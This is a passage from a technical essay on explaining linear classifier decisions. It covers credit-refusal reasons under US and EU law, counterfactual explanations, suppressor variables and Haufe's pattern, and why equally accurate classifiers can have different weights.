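Under this comment, the reasons must relate only to factors "actually scored in the system", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence"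 instead of "too short a period of residence" and leave out even the sign of the weight. This fits poorly with the senators' hope that applicants would learn something.

The words "actually scored" matter for the choice of method. If a lender's software gave Carol's reminder letters a Shapley value of −1.0, the lender might list them as a reason for refusal. But the letters have zero weight, so it would be hard to argue that the system scored them.

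To select the reasons, the lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points for that factor in a group of applicants. The comment describes using either applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. Lenders may use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison.

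Both comparisons use w(x − r), where w is the factor's weight, x is the applicant's value and r is the group's average value. The applicant gets wx points for the factor and the group averages wr, so the applicant's shortfall is wr − wx. When the group is all applicants, the shortfalls equal the Shapley values that ignore correlation, with the sign reversed.

The comment is still in force, although the CFPB has changed related guidance and rules. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained how the duty applied to complex algorithms. For instance, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, the lender could probably not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew this circular and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025. In April 2026 it issued a rule that ended liability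 under Regulation B for practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B* (2026) lists the official interpretations that this rule amended, and those on refusal notices are not among them. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and the CFPB's website still had both comparisons in August.

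A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The circular quotes the statute's definition, which ranks the factors by their effect on the score but does not specify a baseline for measuring that effect.

### One refusal with two main reasons

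The choice between the CFPB's two groups can change the main reason for a refusal. In an invented example, a scorecard has a pass mark of 100 and three factors: length of residence, credit use (the share of their card limits that applicants have borrowed, with more points for borrowing less) and payment history. The lender refuses an applicant who gets 10, 20 and 30 points on these factors, a total of 60.

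| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Credit use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 105 | 45 | 110 | 50 |

The applicant did worst on credit use when compared with people who only just passed, but worst on payment history when compared with all applicants. A lender could send either answer and follow the comment, even though the weights, the applicant and the refusal are the same.

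Both answers are arithmetically correct, because each column of shortfalls splits up the distance between the applicant and a different group. In this example, people who only just pass tend to have mediocre payment histories and make up for them by borrowing little on their cards. The applicant's payment history is not much worse than theirs, but the applicant's credit use is much worse. Among all applicants, good payment histories and heavy card borrowing are both more common, so the order of the two features reverses.

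Using the maximum score for each factor as the baseline gives another answer. Suppose the maximums are 65 points for length of residence, 60 for credit use and 70 for payment history. The applicant is then 55, 40 and 40 points below them, so the main reason is length of residence. Each of the three factors therefore comes first under some baseline, although a lender could not safely rely on this one, because its results here do not resemble those of either permitted comparison.

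The group near the pass mark may be the better comparison, because a refused applicant presumably wants to know what successful applicants had that they lacked, and the average of all applicants includes many people the lender also refused. But this group may be small, which makes its averages unreliable, and its membership changes whenever the lender moves the pass mark. The average of all applicants doesn't depend on the pass mark, though it will shift if an advertising campaign attracts a different sort of customer.

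The choice of baseline may make little practical difference with only three factors, because the lender can list all three and the comment does not require any particular order. But if there are fifteen factors and room for about four reasons, the baseline can determine whether a factor appears in the notice.

No breakdown of the points gives the right reason for a refusal that the points did not decide. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the CFPB requires the notice to give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an applicant passes the scorecard but an employee refuses the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from the employee's review, even if the scorecard used some of the same factors.

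### A refused phone contract in Austria

European law also gives people a right to an explanation, but doesn't set a formula for choosing the reasons. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The company told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

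The judgment does not describe the company's method, so it is unclear what was equal. The phrase could also be true of the invented scorecard, but it would explain very little. One point for residence adds as much to the scorecard's total as one point for payment history, so in that sense the three factors have equal weighting. But the applicant's shortfalls on those factors are unequal, at 10, 25 and 10 against one group and 15, 10 and 25 against the other.

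The score that the company gave CK also indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the operator had refused her on the ground that she was not creditworthy. Even a perfect breakdown of that score would therefore probably not have explained the refusal. The Court held that the company had to explain how it obtained the result of the "actual" profiling, and to explain any difference between that result and the score it gave her.

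When CK tried to enforce the 2019 decision, a court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* calls the last item "feature engineering disclosure" because it covers the step from raw information to features. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. For a linear scorer, the formula, values and intervals would be enough to reproduce the score, but identifying a main reason would also require a baseline. The list of other people's scores could supply one if it broke each score down by factor.

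On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It added in paragraph 59 that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The company could not refuse outright by claiming a trade secret. It had to submit the material it considered secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

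A lender with a three-line scorecard might argue that the Court's objection to complexity does not apply. Dan's case suggests a different objection, that even a formula that is easy to understand only partly explains a single decision. Anyone who can multiply can follow the formula used to refuse Dan, but the formula alone does not single out the recent move.

In paragraph 62 the Court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court did not require this form of explanation, and *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, observes that the judgment left open what counts as meaningful information.

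In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines that add detail on the right to explanation, open for comment until 26 May. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft asks organisations for a general explanation, usually before any decision, that includes the overall weighting of the factors. On request, they should also give a personal explanation with the weighting of the factors in the specific decision. For a linear classifier, the overall weighting corresponds roughly to the weights, and the weighting in a specific decision to the features' contributions.

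PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the draft uses a linear model as its example of one that is easy to explain. The model predicts the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for every square metre. For more complex models, the authority discusses programs that calculate Shapley values, and it recommends plain wording. A refused borrower might read that the amount of the loan requested had the most significant impact. This is clearer than a notice that quotes a variable name, but "most significant" again depends on a baseline, and the borrower would need to know which one the lender used.

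### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual statement gives a change in the applicant's data that would have produced the opposite decision. It is the kind of information the Court described in paragraph 62, and it needs no baseline. It is also easy to calculate for a linear classifier. If the other features stay the same, the change needed in one feature is the gap between the score and the threshold divided by that feature's weight.

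Carol's score is 1.1 below the threshold. An extra $55,000 of income would close the gap (1.1/0.02 = 55), and so would another 11 years at the same address. Each missed payment lowers the score by 0.8, so Carol would also have passed with two fewer. Dan, who is only 0.1 short, would have passed with $5,000 more income or one more year at the address. Dan's address contributed −0.7 because Dan had lived there seven years less than average, but that figure doesn't show that one more year would have been enough.

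The applicant with 60 points on the scorecard needs 40 more. Given the maximum points assumed earlier, the applicant could gain all 40 from any one of the three factors, by going from 10 to 50 for residence, from 20 to 60 for credit use, or from 30 to 70 for payment history. The applicant could also combine smaller gains, such as 25 points for credit use and 15 for payment history. If the scorecard awards points in steps of five, there are 45 ways to gain exactly 40 points without losing points on any factor.

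All 45 statements are true of the same refusal. A lender who reports one of them doesn't have to choose a baseline, but still has to choose which change to report. The lender can base that choice on the applicant's circumstances, but not on the scorecard, because a point counts the same wherever it comes from. Someone with savings can pay off a card within weeks, while points for residence take years to build up and a record of missed payments also takes time to improve. So the most useful statement for this applicant is probably the one about credit use, although payment history was the main reason when the comparison was with all applicants.

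A different statement may be more useful to someone who wants to contest the decision, which the Court considered the main purpose of the right to an explanation. PPC Land describes a case from the Dutch draft in which a Finnish lender's system automatically refused a man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The explanation didn't help him qualify, but it gave him grounds for a complaint and led to a wider debate about algorithmic discrimination. A lender free to choose among true counterfactuals could instead have told him that he would have got the loan with a higher income.

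The Dutch authority warns that organisations may have to supplement both counterfactuals and lists of weighted factors with other information. One reason is that a counterfactual keeps all the other features fixed, which people often cannot do. If Dan took a job in another town that paid $5,000 more, Dan's score would rise by 0.1 and just reach zero, because Dan has no years at the old address to lose. If Carol did the same, Carol would lose ten years at the address, which would take a full point off the score. A counterfactual also applies only to the classifier that made the decision, so if the lender raises the pass mark or retrains the scorecard before the applicant comes back, the 40 extra points may no longer be enough.

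## Does a large weight mean that the feature distinguishes the classes?

A large weight does not establish that a feature is associated with the class, meaning that the feature, taken alone, differs between the two classes. Many people read a large weight as evidence of an association, and they are often right, but a feature with no association can still need one of the largest weights in the classifier. The lender's formula, for example, shows that missed payments lowered Carol's score, but not that borrowers who miss payments default more often than borrowers who don't.

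Suppose a honey packer wants to catch underfilled jars. A full jar holds 500 grams of honey and an underfilled one holds 450, but the glass itself weighs anything from 200 to 300 grams. If a filled jar weighs 720 grams, it could be a full jar with 220 grams of glass or an underfilled one with 270. The packer can tell which by weighing each jar before and after filling and checking whether the difference is above 475 grams. This is a linear classifier with a weight of 1 on the filled jar's mass and −1 on the empty jar's mass. The two weights are equally large, but the empty jar's mass alone is useless for finding underfilled jars, because heavy glass is as common among full jars as among underfilled ones.

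In symbols, if y is the honey and d is the glass, the features are x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, so x₁ − x₂ = y. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it cancels a disturbance in another feature. The idea is older than machine learning. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, cite a 1941 survey on predicting personal adjustment. Stefan Haufe and colleagues brought the idea into the debate about reading classifiers in 2014 with their brain-imaging paper *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

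### When the two features share only part of their noise

The glass weighs the same before and after filling, so the packer can remove the disturbance completely. Two real measurements usually share only some of their noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case of this kind. The class z is +1 or −1, equally often, and the features are

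x₁ = z + h₁ and x₂ = h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are normally distributed noise. Let both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8.

A classifier that has only x₁ should choose +1 when x₁ is above zero. It errs when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens in 16 per cent of cases, so its accuracy is 84 per cent. A classifier that has only x₂ can do no better than chance.

Now let the score be x₁ + kx₂. Since x₂ averages zero in both classes, the average score is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, whatever k is. The choice of k affects only the noise in the score, which has a variance of

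1 + 1.6k + k²

The variance of the noise is smallest at k = −0.8, where it equals 0.36. The standard deviation then falls from 1 to 0.6, and accuracy rises to 95 per cent. Plain subtraction (k = −1) would give 94 per cent, because it adds more of the noise in x₂ that x₁ does not share.

The general formula for the best weights multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix Σ:

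w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so its inverse has 1/0.36 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 elsewhere. The difference between the class means is (2, 0), so the weights are (5.56, −4.44), which are proportional to (1, −0.8). No rule, linear or not, is more accurate on such data, and logistic regression approaches these weights as the training set grows. With x₁ fixed, increasing x₂ by one unit divides the odds of class +1 by about 85, although x₂ has the same distribution in both classes.

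The classifier does depend on x₂, and the weight on x₂ is useful, since removing x₂ and retraining lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points. For an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the classifier chooses −1. With x₁ alone, it would have chosen +1. Measured from the average input, which is zero for both features, x₂ contributes more to this score than x₁ does and so determines the class.

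x₂ is still informative once x₁ is known. Someone who knows only that x₁ is 0.5 should give class +1 a probability of 0.73. If they then learn that x₂ is 1, the probability falls to 0.16, and if they learn that x₂ is 0, it rises to 0.94. In the benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues accept that a suppressor depends on the class given the other features, but they think such features may be of little interest in practice. That depends on the application, and the packer has good reason to keep the record of empty weights.

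### The pattern

Haufe's group proposed reporting a second set of numbers alongside the classifier. They call the weights a filter, because the weights extract a signal from a mixture, and the new numbers a pattern, because these describe how the signal appears in the measurements. Each feature's entry in the pattern is its covariance with the classifier's score.

In the noisy example the score is s = x₁ − 0.8x₂. The variance of x₁ is 2, of which 1 comes from the class and 1 from the noise, and the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 0.8. So

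Cov(x₁, s) = 2 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.36

Cov(x₂, s) = 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0

and the pattern is (1.36, 0). The suppressor gets nothing. The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for the first entry leaves out the variance that comes from the class and would give 0.36 here, but the zero is the same.

With several features, the whole pattern is the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by the weights. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) also gives a version divided by the variance of the score. In the example that variance is 1.36, and the result is (1, 0). These are the coefficients of z in the equations that generated x₁ and x₂. An entry in this version of the pattern is the amount by which the feature tends to be higher in cases where the score is one point higher, whereas a weight is the amount by which the score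 rises when the feature is one unit higher, with the other features held fixed.

The zero follows from how the weights are calculated. The best weights come from multiplying the difference between the class means by an inverse covariance matrix, and multiplying those weights by the covariance matrix to get the pattern undoes that step. A linear discriminant classifier uses this formula, so if it is trained without regularisation, its pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. Anyone with the labelled data could compute that difference without training a classifier.

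However, the pattern measures each feature's association with the score, and the score can be a poor proxy for the class. Suppose that heavy regularisation leaves the classifier with weights of (1, −0.5). The covariance of x₂ with the score is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the pattern has a nonzero entry for x₂ even though x₂ still has no association with the class. This may correctly describe a classifier that has removed too little noise, but a reader who wants to know about the classes would do better to compare the class means directly.

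The pattern can't replace the weights, either. A classifier that used (1.36, 0) as its weights would ignore x₂ and fall back to 84 per cent accuracy. It would disagree with the original on about 15 per cent of inputs, and the original would be right in about seven out of eight of them.

### Brain maps and blood pressure

Brain researchers often train a linear classifier on recordings from many places in the brain, for instance to tell patients from healthy people, and then colour a map of the brain according to the weights. Neighbouring sensors pick up much of the same noise, so suppression can easily occur in these data. Wilming and colleagues point out that readers of such a map typically assume that a highlighted region is related to the disease, or even causes it.

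Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region and uses a recording from an unaffected region to remove noise. A map of the weights highlights both regions, so a doctor who used it to find where the seizures arise would have two candidates, one of them healthy. A map of the pattern would highlight only the region with the seizures, so it is the better map for this purpose.

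Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a classifier does better if it corrects for age. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that healthy people have a blood pressure of 100 plus half their age, and that the disease adds 20. The score

blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 110

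is then +10 for everyone with the disease and −10 for everyone without it. A 40-year-old with a reading of 140 has the disease, and an 80-year-old with the same reading is healthy. The weight on age is negative, and someone might conclude that age protects people from the disease, although it is equally common at every age.

A classifier can make a similar correction for sex. In an example from Wilming and colleagues, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker differs between them. A classifier that subtracts each sex's normal level diagnoses the disease more accurately. A clinician who saw the weight on sex might wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

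Haufe and colleagues extend the argument to protected attributes in hiring. A large weight on such an attribute does not prove that the model treats it as a sign of poor work, because the model may only be removing variation that the attribute causes in another feature. They also question whether such a model "uses" the attribute at all. It seems to, since two applicants whose files were identical except for sex would get different scores. The applicant with the lower score might reasonably object, even if the designer could show that the correction made the predictions more accurate.

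### Which explanation methods give credit to a suppressor

Haufe's group formalized the requirement as the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature to which it gives nonzero importance is statistically associated with the class. The weights of a linear classifier lack this property, as the honey jar example shows, and so do most of the popular methods that Wilming and colleagues analyzed mathematically in their two-feature case.

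The table shows the results of applying several of these methods to the noisy example, where the weights are (1, −0.8). For methods that explain a single decision, the input is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.

| Method | What it measures | Result for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Change in the score per unit of x₂ | −0.8 |
| Partial dependence | Average score if everyone's x₂ became 1 | −0.8 |
| Shapley value, ignoring correlation | Contribution from the average | −0.8 |
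| Shapley value, using correlation | Average change in the expected score | −0.39 |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy after shuffling x₂ among the cases | Falls from 95% to 78% |
| Nearest counterfactual | Smallest move to the threshold | Lower x₂ by 0.15, raise x₁ by 0.18 |
| Marginal plot | Average score of cases in which x₂ is 1 | 0 |
| Pattern | Covariance with the score | 0 |

Partial dependence and the marginal plot differ by 0.8 at x₂ = 1. Partial dependence sets x₂ to 1 for every case and leaves x₁ unchanged, which lowers the average score by 0.8. The marginal plot averages the score only over cases where x₂ is already 1. In those cases, x₁ is also 0.8 higher than usual on average, because the two features share noise, and the two effects cancel.

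The Shapley value of x₂ is nonzero even when the calculation takes the correlation into account, because x₂ is informative once x₁ is known. Revealing x₂ first leaves the expected score at zero. Revealing x₁ first raises it to 0.48, and revealing x₂ then lowers it to −0.3. The changes due to x₂ in the two orders are therefore 0 and −0.78, which average to −0.39.

Another popular program, LIME, fits a small linear model to a classifier's outputs around one input. When the classifier is linear, LIME returns approximately the classifier's own weights, so it also assigns importance to the suppressor.

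Wilming and colleagues add that trusting only the top-ranked features does not reliably exclude suppressors. With a noise correlation of −0.8 and noise variances of 1 in x₁ and 0.15 in x₂, the suppressor x₂ has about twice the weight of the informative feature x₁. Standardising the weights gives the informative feature the larger weight, about 0.62 against 0.35, and does so for any choice of variances and correlation in this two-feature set-up.

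Standardising doesn't always help, though. Suppose two features each contain the class signal, their own independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a shared disturbance with a standard deviation of 2. A third feature equals the shared disturbance. The best weights are proportional to (1, 1, −2). After standardising, they become 2.4, 2.4 and −4, so the feature with no association with the class has the largest weight in magnitude.

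Wilming and colleagues also tested explanation methods on 100 synthetic data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected a patch in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, and every pixel also contained noise. The upper right corner alone therefore held no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to reduce the disturbance in the upper left.

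The researchers trained logistic regression classifiers without regularisation, which were almost perfectly accurate when the class signal was strongest. They then measured how well each method separated the pixels that the class affected from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while the pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance scores were much lower in the lower left corner, where the class signal was undisturbed, than in the upper right, which had none.

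These results are less damaging to the low-scoring methods than they sound, because the test counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class. A method that correctly reports dependence therefore loses points for every suppressor it finds, while the pattern does well because it measures association. The experiment does show that people will be misled if they treat the output of LIME or permutation importance as a list of features that differ between the classes. The paper concedes that the influence of suppressors in real data is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

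### Features that carry some signal and also cancel noise

Perfect suppressors are probably rare, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect real ones to have exactly zero correlation with the class. A more typical feature carries some information about the class and shares noise with other features. We can model this by changing the second feature in the noisy example to x₂ = az + h₂, where a is the strength of the class signal in x₂. The best weights are then proportional to (1 − 0.8a, a − 0.8).

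| Signal in x₂ (a) | Accuracy with x₂ alone | Best weights | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | (1, −0.8) | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | (1, −0.5) | 87% |
| 0.8 | 79% | (1, 0) | 84% |
| 1 | 84% | (1, 1) | 85% |

When a is 0.5, x₂ tends to be higher in class +1 and alone predicts the class correctly 69 per cent of the time, but its weight is negative. When a is 0.8, x₂ alone is a fairly good predictor, but its weight is zero because it adds no information beyond x₁. A zero weight is therefore no evidence that a feature fails to distinguish the classes. Carol's reminder letters also had a weight of zero, although they always matched the missed payments. In every row the pattern is proportional to (1, a), so it recovers the strength of the signal in both features.

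All of these cases can occur in one model. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the pattern to additive models, which replace each weight with a curve, so a feature's effect on the score need not follow a straight line. They applied their method, PatternGAM, to hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database and to the COMPAS data on reoffending. In both, they separated real information about the outcome from suppression that would mislead someone reading the curves in the usual way.

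Clark and colleagues point to three features in the model that predicts deaths in hospital. The first is uninformative about mortality on its own but affects the model's output, like x₂ in the table's first row. The second is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction, as in the second row. The third predicts mortality on its own, but the combined model does not use it, as in the third row.

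Age in the wage data was another case of opposite directions. Clark's presentation of the paper includes a medical example from work by Jörg Martin and Haufe. An ordinary Shapley analysis suggested that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes. An analysis that accounted for the causal relations between the features gave the opposite sign, as did a fit with body mass index alone.

### Extending the pattern to curved boundaries

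A neural network has no single list of weights to convert into a pattern. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore start from a local explanation, such as the small linear model that LIME fits around one input. They take the training examples near that input and measure how each feature varies with the small model's score. The result, which they call PatternLocal, is a pattern for the neighbourhood of that input.

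They illustrate it with a problem that no linear classifier can solve. There are two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and the class depends on whether their signs agree. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, so x₃ is a record of the disturbance. The best score is

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

and around any input a linear approximation has weights proportional to

(x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃)

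At the input (3, 0, 1), for example, the weights are proportional to (1, 2, 1), so x₃, the record of the disturbance, has the same weight as x₁. But the covariance of x₃ with this local score is (1 − 2 + 1) times the variance of d, which is zero. This calculation uses covariances from the whole population. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, PatternLocal used only local data and gave x₃ almost no credit, while LIME and two other methods gave it a substantial share.

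The example also shows a problem with the statistical association property. The class depends on whether two signs agree, and x₁ alone gives no information about that because s₂ is equally likely to have either sign. The same is true of x₂. None of the three features is associated with the class when taken alone, so a method with the property would have to give all of them zero. PatternLocal sensibly assigns importance to x₁ and x₂, but it can do so only because it looks for association within a neighbourhood. Wilming and colleagues had conceded in their earlier benchmark paper that information may lie entirely in the relations between features. This problem does not arise for a linear classifier with normally distributed noise, but elsewhere "associated with the class when taken alone" is too narrow a definition of an important feature.

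Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on artificial images in which the correct pixels are known. They also found its explanations physiologically plausible for electrical recordings from people imagining movements. The second result is weaker evidence, because an explanation can seem plausible just by matching what researchers already believe.

A newer experiment suggests that suppression may not be the main problem with explanations of deep networks. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In another, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it held no information about the class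 but might act as a suppressor. The third version had no watermarks.

The networks trained on the uneven version learned to rely on the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the researchers tested them on pictures with evenly distributed watermarks. All five explanation methods highlighted the watermark whenever it was present in the test picture, even for networks trained without watermarks. Ideally, they would have highlighted it for the networks that relied on it and mostly ignored it for the others. The presence of the watermark accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while the relation between watermark and class in training accounted for at most 3 per cent. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps.

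The weights of a linear classifier cannot behave in this way because they are the same for every picture, but contributions can. If the baseline is zero, a bright pixel with a value of 200 contributes a hundred times as much as a dark pixel with a value of 2 and the same weight. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark received substantially less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels, as one would expect if the arbitrary zero point is part of the problem.

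### The classifier or the data

Whether x₂ should get credit depends on whether the explanation is meant to be "true to the model" or "true to the data", a choice named in the title of a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* An explanation of the model credits x₂ because changing it changes the output, while an explanation of the data gives it zero because it is the same in both classes. For Shapley values, Janzing and colleagues (2020), whose work Wilming and colleagues discuss, favored explaining the model. They argued against filling in missing features from their correlations, the practice that gave Carol's reminder letters a share of the blame.

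Haufe and colleagues reply that an account of the model alone is seldom what people need. They say people use explanations to check models and data, make scientific discoveries, and find out what to change, and they argue that each of these uses requires methods with the statistical association property. They apply the argument to even the simplest linear models, because nobody can interpret the weights for these purposes without knowing how the training data arose. Someone who sees only weights of 1 and −1 can't tell whether the classifier is combining two pieces of evidence or using one feature to remove noise from the other.

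They are right about scientific discovery. A neuroscientist who studies a region because of its large weight may spend years on a source of noise. The neuroscientist should look at the pattern, or at the difference between the class means, before claiming that a region is related to the disease.

They are also largely right about finding out what to change, at least when the aim is to change something in the world. In the blood pressure example, changing the age recorded on a patient's form would not cure the disease. But association isn't enough here either, as Haufe and colleagues say, because treating a symptom need not affect the condition that causes it.

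The argument is weakest when someone wants to check the model. Haufe and colleagues consider a case much like the honey jars and claim that changing x₂ would not affect the model's output. This is true if the packer pours the honey into a jar 30 grams heavier, because the filled weight and the empty weight both rise by 30 and the score stays the same. But if a clerk mistakenly enters an empty weight 30 grams too high, only x₂ changes, and the score falls by 30. A full jar then scores 470, below the threshold of 475, and the packer rejects it.

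In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues object to experiments that change one feature at a time, arguing that correlated features cannot vary independently. In nature they often can't, but records and instruments go wrong one at a time. If the sensor for x₂ in the noisy example starts to read two units too high, accuracy falls from 95 to 58 per cent. An engineer who had only the pattern, which is zero for x₂, would have no reason to check that sensor, whereas the weight of −0.8 shows that the fault lowers every score by 1.6.

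Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a developer may want to know which features a model uses in order to remove the others, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. These concessions fit poorly with their claim that the purposes people have in mind all require association. If a developer deleted x₂ because its pattern is zero, the classifier would make more than three times as many mistakes.

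## Would an equally accurate classifier have the same weights?

An equally accurate classifier often has different weights. The weights can differ greatly even when two classifiers give the same output in every case. Suppose "wire" and "transfer" always occur together in an office's training mail, so their counts are equal in every message. If the filter should add 4 to the score each time "wire transfer" appears, any two weights for these words that sum to 4 will work.

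| Weight on "wire" | Weight on "transfer" | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | −6 | 136 | 16 |

Someone who read these weights as criteria would describe three different filters. With (4, 0), the filter ignores "transfer". With (2, 2), it treats the words alike. With (10, −6), it seems to count "transfer" as a sign of wanted mail, or to use it as a suppressor variable. Yet each training message gets the same score from all three, so the labelled messages provide no evidence for one over another.

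A penalty on the weights can select among equally accurate splits. A squared penalty selects the even split, because moving an amount d from one word to the other raises the penalty from 8 to 8 + 2d². An absolute-value penalty rules out (10, −6) but does not distinguish (4, 0) from (2, 2), since every split without a negative weight has a penalty of 4. The result then depends on the training program. A program that adjusts one weight at a time typically puts all the weight on the first word it adjusts. The learned weights therefore depend partly on the penalty and the program.

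The squared penalty does not always divide the credit evenly, either. Suppose a lender sends exactly two reminder letters for every missed payment, and each missed payment, together with its letters, should lower the score by 4. A squared penalty gives a weight of −0.8 to missed payments and −1.6 to letters, so the letters account for 3.2 of the 4 points. An absolute-value penalty gives −2 to letters and nothing to missed payments. Both penalties put more weight on letters only because there are two per missed payment, so a smaller weight on letters has the same effect on the score.

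These choices affect the scores once the data change. A message with "transfer" but no "wire" would gain nothing, gain 2 points or lose 6, depending on which of the three filters the office had installed.

### Features that nearly coincide

Exact duplicates are easy to find and delete. Strong correlation among features, or collinearity, is more common and has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose two normally distributed features have equal spread and a correlation of 0.99, and each classifier's threshold is its average score. Classifiers with weights (4, 0) and (2, 2) then give different decisions in about 2 per cent of cases, while those with weights (10, −6) and (2, 2) differ in about 9 per cent.

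The labels now contain only a little information about how to divide the weight. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.99 makes the standard error of each weight about seven times as large as it would be without correlation, but it makes the sum of the two weights more certain. A new sample may therefore move the weights far in opposite directions and leave their sum almost unchanged.

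The wage data are close to the extreme case, because age almost exactly equals experience plus education plus six. The weights per year were −0.031 for age, 0.035 for experience and 0.055 for education. Adding any number to the weight on age and subtracting it from the other two shifts the predictions for everyone in the survey by nearly the same amount. Adjusting the constant can cancel that shift, so the predictions hardly change. Adding 0.031 gives weights of 0, 0.004 and 0.024. Adding 0.04 gives 0.009, −0.005 and 0.015, which reverses the signs of the weights on age and experience.

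### Weights that training leaves where they started

When a linear classifier has more features than training examples, the examples cannot fully determine its weights, even if no two features are alike. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss in logistic regression step by step, only adds multiples of training examples to the weights. It therefore never changes the part of the weight vector perpendicular to all the examples, which has no effect on their scores.

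Suppose the only training example contains one "wire" and one "transfer", and gradient descent minimises the squared difference between its score and 4. Every step adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them never changes. Training from (0, 0) ends at (2, 2), from (2, −2) at (4, 0), and from (8, −8) at (10, −6). *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) notes that gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Starting at zero therefore has the effect of a slight squared penalty, even if the designer didn't add one.

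A filter with 10,000 words and 500 training messages has at least 9,500 independent directions of this kind. The simplest example is the weight of a word that occurs in none of the messages. That weight stays at its starting value, usually zero, which shows only that the messages contained no evidence about the word. If the designer adds a squared penalty, training gradually shrinks the part of the weights that lies along these directions to zero. The starting values then no longer matter, but the labels still don't affect this part.

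### When a line separates the classes perfectly

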